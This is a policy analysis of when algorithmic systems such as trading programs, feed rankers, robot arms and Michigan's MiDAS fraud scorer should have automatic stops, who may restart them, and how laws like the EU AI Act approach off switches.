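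It is hard to say whether the order was a false stop. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If the same were true on freeways, Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers had 100, so a ban would cause 82 more if people drove themselves instead. But the figure comes from the company, and freeway driving is different from city driving.

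Officials have little reason to give those 82 crashes enough weight. The public would blame the state if a driverless car hit a road worker after officials had let it keep operating, but wouldn't trace an ordinary car crash to the ban. Because officials get much more blame for a missed stop than for a false one, they will tend to stop too early and restart too late. They can reduce this bias by keeping the order narrow and setting a date to review it.

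### The EU AI Act's stop button

The EU's AI Act contains the most general legal duty to make systems stoppable. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If an organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

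Neither article requires an automatic stop, sets a threshold or says who may restart the system. The phrase "reason to think" leaves the user of the system to decide how much evidence is enough. Knight Capital's staff had good reason to think something was wrong within minutes of the market opening, but still took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. They lacked a procedure, and a legal duty to suspend a system helps only if it leads a company to prepare a procedure in advance.

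The two articles also reach few of the systems that this reference has covered.

| System | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? |
|---|---|
| Trading program | No. The high-risk financial uses are judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance |
| Social media recommender | Not normally |
| Driverless car | Not directly, because vehicle-approval law covers it |
| Learned safety function in a factory machine | Not directly, because the main requirements come through the Machinery Regulation |
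| Learned controller that only saves energy | Not as a safety component |
| Learned safety system in a water or electricity supply | Yes |
| Insulin pump with learned dosing | Usually, as a medical device that needs outside assessment |

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety systems in water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even if the duties had applied worldwide when the incidents happened, they would not have covered Knight's router, Citigroup's basket of orders, Facebook's faulty ranker or Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

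The gap is smaller than it appears for trading, because RTS 6 already requires firms in the EU to have a kill function and a policy on using it. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, but outside a crisis no one has to define in advance when a recommender should stop.

### A kill switch for AI trading

The Bank of England has begun to ask whether AI trading needs its own stop mechanism. In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026) described a risk of trading firms using AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. If many agents react in the same way to the same event, they could worsen a market fall. She said firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research for now, but this could change quickly.

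The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to see which features of the agents' design lead them to behave alike. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. On 30 September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had gone further and called for a kill switch.

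Neither of these is a rule. According to Popowicz, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, has warned that AI is increasing those threats and making them more intertwined. In its November assessment, the committee warned about the borrowing behind AI investment, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). A kill switch for trading programs would not address that debt.

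A switch that stopped all trading would mostly duplicate existing market-wide halts, except in Europe, where exchanges have none. A switch that stopped only AI agents would be new and much harder to build, because someone would first have to know which orders came from agents and which agents shared a model. A firm may know this about its own orders, but it can't see that 30 others are using the same faulty model, which is the best argument for giving a public authority some role.

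The switch could also remove the wrong orders. Suppose 30 firms' agents run on one model, and after a false news report 20 sell and 10 buy. Stopping all 30 would end the selling but also remove 10 buyers, which may matter more if human traders have already pulled back. Stopping only the sellers would keep the buyers but would amount to a ban on selling, and investors who feared a ban would sell before it came.

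A more modest version could use existing powers. Under ESMA's draft, which keeps much of the existing standard, a trading venue must be able to suspend a member's access at a regulator's request and then cancel the member's waiting orders. A regulator that learned of a fault in a widely used model could ask venues to suspend the affected firms one by one. This would be slower than a single switch, but everyone else could keep trading.

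Breeden also said that having a person involved in every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. If so, the firm's own automatic limits, rather than a person at the central bank, have to act first against a fault that spreads in seconds. The authority's main job would be to check those limits beforehand and decide when the agents may trade again.

### Should thresholds be public?

Publishing a threshold lets outsiders check it. The 250-point trigger for US market halts was public, so in 1996 anyone could work out how far it had shrunk as a share of the Dow. Citigroup's limit on price moves was internal, and it stayed at its looser pandemic level for two years without a review.

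But publishing a threshold may strengthen the magnet effect, and it lets manipulators know exactly how far to push the price. Many European exchanges keep their thresholds secret, though Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether secrecy helps.

RTS 7a is a compromise that would require venues to publish how their halts work, the reference price they use, the minimum length of a halt and the limits of any price collar. The list doesn't include the price move that triggers a full halt, though venues would report their settings to regulators every year. In its response, *ESMA Consultation*, the federation of European exchanges (FESE) supports more openness about circuit breakers but wants venues to decide whether to disclose further settings.

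ESMA first proposed that venues also publish information about triggered halts at least once a year. Several respondents warned that detailed figures could mislead investors, and some warned that the figures could help manipulators. ESMA dropped the proposal and asked venues to describe their halts to regulators instead.

The warning about manipulation is convincing for detailed, recent data, but much less so for annual totals. A manipulator learns very little from a report in March that a venue halted trading 400 times the year before, but an investor could learn a good deal from it if a similar venue had only 20 halts. A better objection, from one respondent, was that venues might loosen their thresholds to keep the published number low. To counter this, venues could also publish a figure that would rise if they did so, such as the number of times a price moved more than 10% within five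 minutes without a halt.

The operator should publish the exact threshold only if the trigger signal is hard to manipulate. Pushing an index of 500 large companies down by 7% would be very expensive, so publishing that threshold gives a manipulator little help. Investors also need to know when they might be unable to sell. A small company's share price is much easier to move, and a shop's complaint count is easier still. For signals like these, the operator should publish the method and give the exact number only to a regulator or an independent auditor.

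A venue could also publish a range, such as a 4.5% to 5.5% price move, and choose the exact threshold within it at random each morning. Outsiders could judge whether the range was sensible, but a manipulator would not know how far to push the price. European exchanges already end their auctions at a random moment for a similar reason. A random threshold may do little about the magnet effect, though, because nervous investors could start selling as the fall neared 4.5%.

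Secrecy is hardest to justify when the operator is also the only one who knows how often the stop was triggered, as with Facebook's virality breaker in 2020.

### Who may restart?

A restart rule must first specify what happens if nobody makes a decision. A market halt ends on a timer, because investors need to trade and the halt isn't meant to fix a fault. Ofcom's 90-day limit has a similar effect. Expiry is a sensible default for emergency limits on what people can see or share, since a company might otherwise leave them in place indefinitely. But a trading program that has malfunctioned should stay off until someone decides to restart it, because time alone won't repair it.

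For most stops, the company can make the decision itself, but the team that earns money from the system should not decide alone. Under RTS 6, blocked orders can already go out only after the risk department has checked them. A platform could similarly require its safety staff to agree before the recommendation team restores a ranker. For this to work, the safety staff need independence, including some assurance that the company won't break up their team, as Facebook did with the team that designed its election measures.

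Asking a regulator to approve every restart would be too slow. If a halt costs $10,000 an hour and approval takes two days, each false stop costs $480,000, so operators would loosen their thresholds. Outside approval makes more sense after a severe failure, or when the same system has stopped several times in a month and the company still can't explain why.

A public authority that orders a stop should say at the time what evidence would end it. Otherwise the operator can't know what to fix, and officials can keep postponing the decision. Waymo, for example, might have to complete a set number of test runs past simulated road closures without a car entering one. If the cars still failed at one closure in 100, they would get through 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. Passing 300 in a row would therefore be fairly good evidence that the failure rate was below 1%, provided the simulated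 closures resembled the ones the cars mishandled in November.

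## Which algorithms pass the test for an automatic stop?

An algorithm should have an automatic stop if it can do serious harm faster than people can react, a reliable signal shows the harm in time, and stopping is safe. Few systems meet all three conditions, but many of the others can have an automatic limit, which restricts what the algorithm does until someone investigates the problem.

### Six questions

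1. Does harm grow faster than people can respond? If people have time to find the cause, they can usually choose a better remedy than a rule fixed in advance.
2. Can the operator measure a signal of the harm while it is happening? A stop that acts after the penny orders have shipped prevents nothing.
3. Is there a safe fallback? Driverless cars that halted during San Francisco's power cut got in the way of emergency crews.
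4. Is a false stop cheap compared with the harm a true one averts? Under the cost rule, the cheaper a stop is, the weaker the evidence needed to justify it.
5. Can many copies halt at once without damage? Solar plants in California each cut their output to protect themselves, and together they took more than 1,000 megawatts off the grid.
6. Is the stop hard for outsiders to trigger? If it is easy, a rival can use it to shut the system down.

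A system that gets six clear yeses should have an automatic stop. If it fails one of the last four questions, its operator should look for a milder action that passes, such as a cap on order size, and have people review each case. If the harm builds slowly or no signal is reliable enough, people should normally decide whether to stop the system. If there is little harm to avert, ordinary monitoring is enough. Adding the answers into a score would be a mistake, because one serious no can outweigh five yeses.

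| System | Faster than people? | Signal in time? | Safe fallback? | False stop cheap? | Many can halt? | Hard to trigger? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-execution program | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Automatic stop |
| Market maker | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Automatic limit with human review |
| Amplification of a single post | Yes | Partly | Yes | Usually | Yes | No | Automatic limit with human review |
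| Whole social feed | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Stop decided by people |
| Shop's product recommender | No | Yes | Yes | No, as it averts little | Yes | Mostly | Ordinary monitoring |
| Robot arm guided by vision | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes | Automatic stop |
| Learned optimiser in a chemical plant | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Automatic stop |
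| Benefits-fraud scorer | No | Late | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Automatic limit with human review |

### Trading programs

The order-execution program passes only if the trigger is its own malfunction, such as selling more shares than instructed. If the trigger is a 5% market fall, the answer to the fifth question becomes no. The stop should also let through orders that reduce the firm's position, in case the program is halfway through a hedge when it stops.

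A market-making algorithm is harder to stop safely. It offers to buy and sell the same share all day and earns the gap between the two prices. Suppose it bids $19.99, offers at $20.01 and may hold at most 50,000 shares. Other investors sell heavily, and it reaches that limit. A full stop would withdraw both prices, leaving the firm with about $1 million of shares and other investors with one fewer buyer and seller. An automatic limit would withdraw only the bid, so the algorithm could reduce its position by continuing to sell.

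Outsiders can trigger this limit by selling the program 50,000 shares, but doing so is expensive because they have to sell at the program's price. The limit is less useful when a falling market pushes every market maker to its own limit, because all the bids then disappear. A market maker that posts prices far from everyone else's is probably malfunctioning, and a separate check should cut it off completely.

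### Posts, feeds and shop pages

A fast-spreading post isn't necessarily harmful, and an organised group can make a post spread quickly to trigger the stop. The automatic action should therefore be mild. A platform could stop recommending a fast-spreading post but leave it visible, then resume recommending it after three hours if no reviewer has reached it. Some harmful posts would be recommended again when reviewers were busy, but a group that targeted a politician's speech could stop its recommendation for only three hours without a reviewer's decision. The platform could exempt emergency services, because delays matter most for their posts.

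The ranker for the whole feed fails the test mainly on the third and fourth questions. A chronological feed is a poor fallback because it tends to show people more content from untrustworthy sources, and a false stop would affect every user at once. People should decide whether to stop the ranker, with a tested earlier version ready to restore.

Parts of the feed can still pass the test because a false stop there does little harm. Examples are a new ranking model on trial with 1% of users and a filter on posts the platform has already marked as violent.

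The shop's recommender passes several parts of the test, but an automatic stop would prevent too little harm to be worth building. Suppose good recommendations earn the shop £50 an hour, a list of best-sellers earns £30, and a faulty recommender that suggests winter coats in July earns nothing. If the fault goes unnoticed for 12 hours overnight, the shop loses £360 compared with switching to the best-sellers at once. A weekly check of sales and a manual off switch should be enough. Recommending a recalled child seat would be more serious, but the shop can block that one product without stopping the recommender.

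### A robot arm and a chemical plant

A robot arm that finds parts with a camera can hit someone in a fraction of a second. Its automatic stop should use a separate sensor, such as a light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams. If the camera system misidentifies a hand as a part, a stop that relies on the same camera will probably also fail to detect the hand.

The light curtain's distance from the robot arm matters as much as the sensor itself. If a hand can approach at 2 metres a second and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the hand travels 0.6 metres before the arm stops. The curtain therefore has to be at least that far from the arm's reach, plus some allowance for error. A false stop loses a few seconds of production, but workers will look for ways round a device that keeps stopping the arm. An arm carrying something heavy must also keep its grip after it stops.

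For the chemical plant, the answer depends on whether the stop affects only the optimiser or the whole plant. Suppose a learned optimiser saves £200 an hour in energy. If it hands over to a simple controller for three hours when it didn't need to, the plant loses £600. Shutting down the whole plant might cost £100,000, and restarting it is dangerous too. The optimiser can therefore stop on fairly weak evidence, while the plant should shut down only when a separate safety system detects real danger. Runtime assurance works on this principle. If the same optimiser runs several connected units, engineers should check that the simple controllers can take over all of them at once.

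### Slow harm: Michigan's MiDAS

A benefits-fraud scorer looks for signs that people obtained benefits dishonestly. Its harm builds up one household at a time, so people usually have time to find the fault and decide what to do, although this took nearly two years in Michigan.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between an employer's records and a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days, or 14 on paper, MiDAS made a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. The software could not judge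 intent. After a fraud finding, it demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and if the claimant did not pay, it started the seizure of tax refunds.

One common mistake was to average a claimant's wages over the whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. The average is $500 a week, so the claimant seems to have hidden $500 in each week of unemployment. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that this kind of averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in one part of its later review.

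*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final results, which cover findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These shares amount to about 34,000 and 9,900 findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports a better-known figure of 93%, from an earlier review of only some of the cases. In most reversed cases, the agency had overpaid people who had not intended fraud. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake still owed $1,000, but the fraud finding could add $4,000.

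MiDAS made findings without human checks from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. It averaged about 50 wrong findings a day over those 675 days.

### Could appeals have triggered a stop?

The share of fraud findings that judges did not uphold could probably have triggered an automatic stop by the spring of 2014. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that, according to the state auditor, judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%, so not all of those decisions cleared the claimant.

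Judges upheld only 21% of the agency's other decisions, so a rule that acted whenever they upheld fewer than half would have stopped those decisions too. Perhaps it should have, but it would not have singled out the fraud findings. A better rule would compare the two groups. If 79% of ordinary decisions fail on appeal, the agency could suspend automatic fraud findings when at least 174 of the last 200 appealed (87%) fail. That would happen in about 0.2% of checks if fraud findings failed at the same rate as ordinary decisions, and nearly always if their true failure rate were 92%.

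There were enough appeals for this. Judges and the agency settled 4,955 fraud cases from the period through appeals. If these were spread evenly over the period, collecting 200 would have taken less than a month.

Individual rulings also pointed to the fault early. Government Technology reports that on 29 April 2014 a judge threw out a fraud finding and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". If the agency had suspended automatic findings that day, it would have avoided the last 465 days of them. That would have prevented about 23,500 wrong findings if the agency made them at a steady pace, though the pace surely varied.

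Appeals are still a slow signal of harm. In a May 2015 memo, the social-work researcher Luke Shaefer and the lawyer Steve Gray described people who had moved house and learned of a finding only after the 30-day deadline to appeal. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, reprints the memo. The memo put the average age of pending appeals at 78 days, against a federal standard of 30. By April 2015 the backlog of all appeals had passed 26,000. As MiDAS made more wrong findings, each appeal was likely to wait longer, which made the signal even slower.

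Only about 7% of the fraud cases went through appeals, and people with strong grounds may be more likely to appeal. The later review suggests that this did not skew the appeal results much, since the agency also reversed 85% of the unappealed findings that MiDAS had made alone.

The agency could have detected the problem sooner by having examiners pick 50 automatic findings at random each month and investigate each from scratch. At an error rate of 85%, they would have expected to find 42 or 43 wrong, compared with five at a tolerable rate of, say, 10%. The first month's sample would have been enough to show that the error rate was too high, and checking it would have taken 100 hours if each case took two hours. The examiners would have needed to start from scratch because staff who made fraud findings could use the same decision rules as the software, which may help explain why 44% of the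 findings with human involvement also failed.

The number of fraud findings was another warning. Shaefer and Gray calculated that the agency established more than five times as many fraud cases in 2014 as in a typical year. The increase alone didn't prove that the findings were wrong, since better software might catch more real fraud, but it was a good reason to start checking samples of the cases.

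The agency also had a financial reason not to look closely at its findings. According to Shaefer and Gray, a 2011 state law let it keep part of the money it collected. Compensation came too late to change its behaviour. In *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the Michigan Department of Attorney General announced final approval of a $20 million settlement, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended. In a separate case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors. Sutton (2023) wrote that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

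For these reasons a fraud scorer should have an automatic limit, even though its harm is slow. When the results of a sample or of appeals cross the threshold, the program should stop collecting money and making findings, and only recommend cases to examiners. People would then decide whether to repair the scorer or abandon it. A false stop would delay the pursuit of real fraud by some weeks, which is a minor harm compared with a wrongly imposed penalty.

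Appeals would be a poor guide to when the program can restart, because judges would still be overturning old findings months after a repair. Examiners should instead check a new sample of recommendations from the repaired program.

### How widely should the law require stops?

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* has the broadest requirement, which obliges an institution to terminate any AI system that people can no longer control. The Public Voice argues that AI systems must stay under human control and calls this requirement "the ultimate statement of accountability". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2018) submitted the guidelines to the US government in comments from the privacy lawyer Marc Rotenberg. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose signatories include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, goes further and would prohibit developing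 systems that people can't shut off immediately after losing meaningful control.

All eight systems should have an off switch, but this obligation depends on loss of control, not on harm. Michigan's officials never lost control of MiDAS and could have turned off its automatic findings on any day, as they eventually did. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* cites a UN resolution that comes closer to a harm trigger, because it calls on states to stop using AI that poses undue risks to human rights. That wording could well cover MiDAS, though someone would still have to decide which risks are undue. Stopping a system immediately can also be the wrong action, for instance when a robot arm is holding a heavy load.

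Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wants a narrower duty. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft agrees that AI must stay under human control, but it asks for mandatory "safety brakes" only where AI controls critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, the water system and city traffic. Governments would define which systems are risky enough to need them, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft President Answers the Question 'How Do We Best Govern AI?'*. Regulators could then concentrate on the failures that would hurt the most people. But Microsoft also sells AI for many other purposes, so it has an interest in keeping the number of covered systems small.

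The six questions cover more than severity. Knight's router was one broker's program and might not have counted as critical infrastructure, but it needed an automatic stop more than many slower systems that would have counted. A list of high-risk AI could also leave out MiDAS for being too simple. The District Court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it ran on decision rules the agency had supplied.

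A third approach focuses on testing and limiting what a system can do. The University of Michigan's unemployment insurance clinic, which Gray directs, argued for limits. Its proposals, which Gerdes also reprints, would have required an examiner to investigate and sign every fraud finding. They would also have taken disputes over why someone left a job and late questionnaires away from the computer, because a machine could not do the inquiry they need. The clinic also wanted lower penalties, which would reduce the harm from each mistake. It did not oppose stops, and Gray had asked the federal government to investigate the system while it was running.

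These limits suit MiDAS better than any stop would, because they prevent harm without waiting for a signal. CSG, a consulting firm that worked on the project, had also suggested having MiDAS only recommend decisions, which an examiner would review. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified. Reviewing the 40,195 automatic findings at two hours each would have required about 24 full-time examiners, who would have had to do more than apply the same rules by hand.

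Testing before release would also have helped. The agency could have run MiDAS on a few hundred cases that examiners had already investigated and compared the results. But tests can miss faults that come from a botched installation, as at Knight, or that show up only years later, as in Facebook's ranker.

| System | An off switch for every system | Brakes for critical infrastructure only | Testing and limits |
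|---|---|---|---|
| Order-execution program | Too slow unless it is automatic | Might leave it out | Order limits help, but a runaway program still needs a stop |
| Market maker | Useful, but a full stop removes a buyer and a seller | Might leave it out | Price and position limits do most of the work |
| Amplification of a single post | Too slow to catch most posts | Leaves it out | A cap on speed helps little without review |
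| Whole social feed | Suits it, if people have a fallback ready | Leaves it out | Catches faults in new versions but can miss old ones |
| Shop's product recommender | Enough | Rightly leaves it out | Enough |
| Robot arm guided by vision | Too slow to protect a hand | Probably leaves it out | A lower speed helps, but the arm still needs a stop |
| Learned optimiser in a chemical plant | Useful, with an automatic handover as well | May include it, depending on the definition | Needed, along with a separate safety system |
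| Benefits-fraud scorer | Existed in Michigan, but officials used it late | Leaves it out | Suits it best |

None of the three approaches suits all eight systems, but a regulator could combine them. Every consequential system would have an off switch and someone with the authority to use it, and operators would answer the six questions in writing before release. A small operator could do this in an afternoon. Under these rules, Michigan's agency would have had to explain how it would detect wrong fraud findings, and to set up its sample checks before MiDAS sent the first questionnaire.
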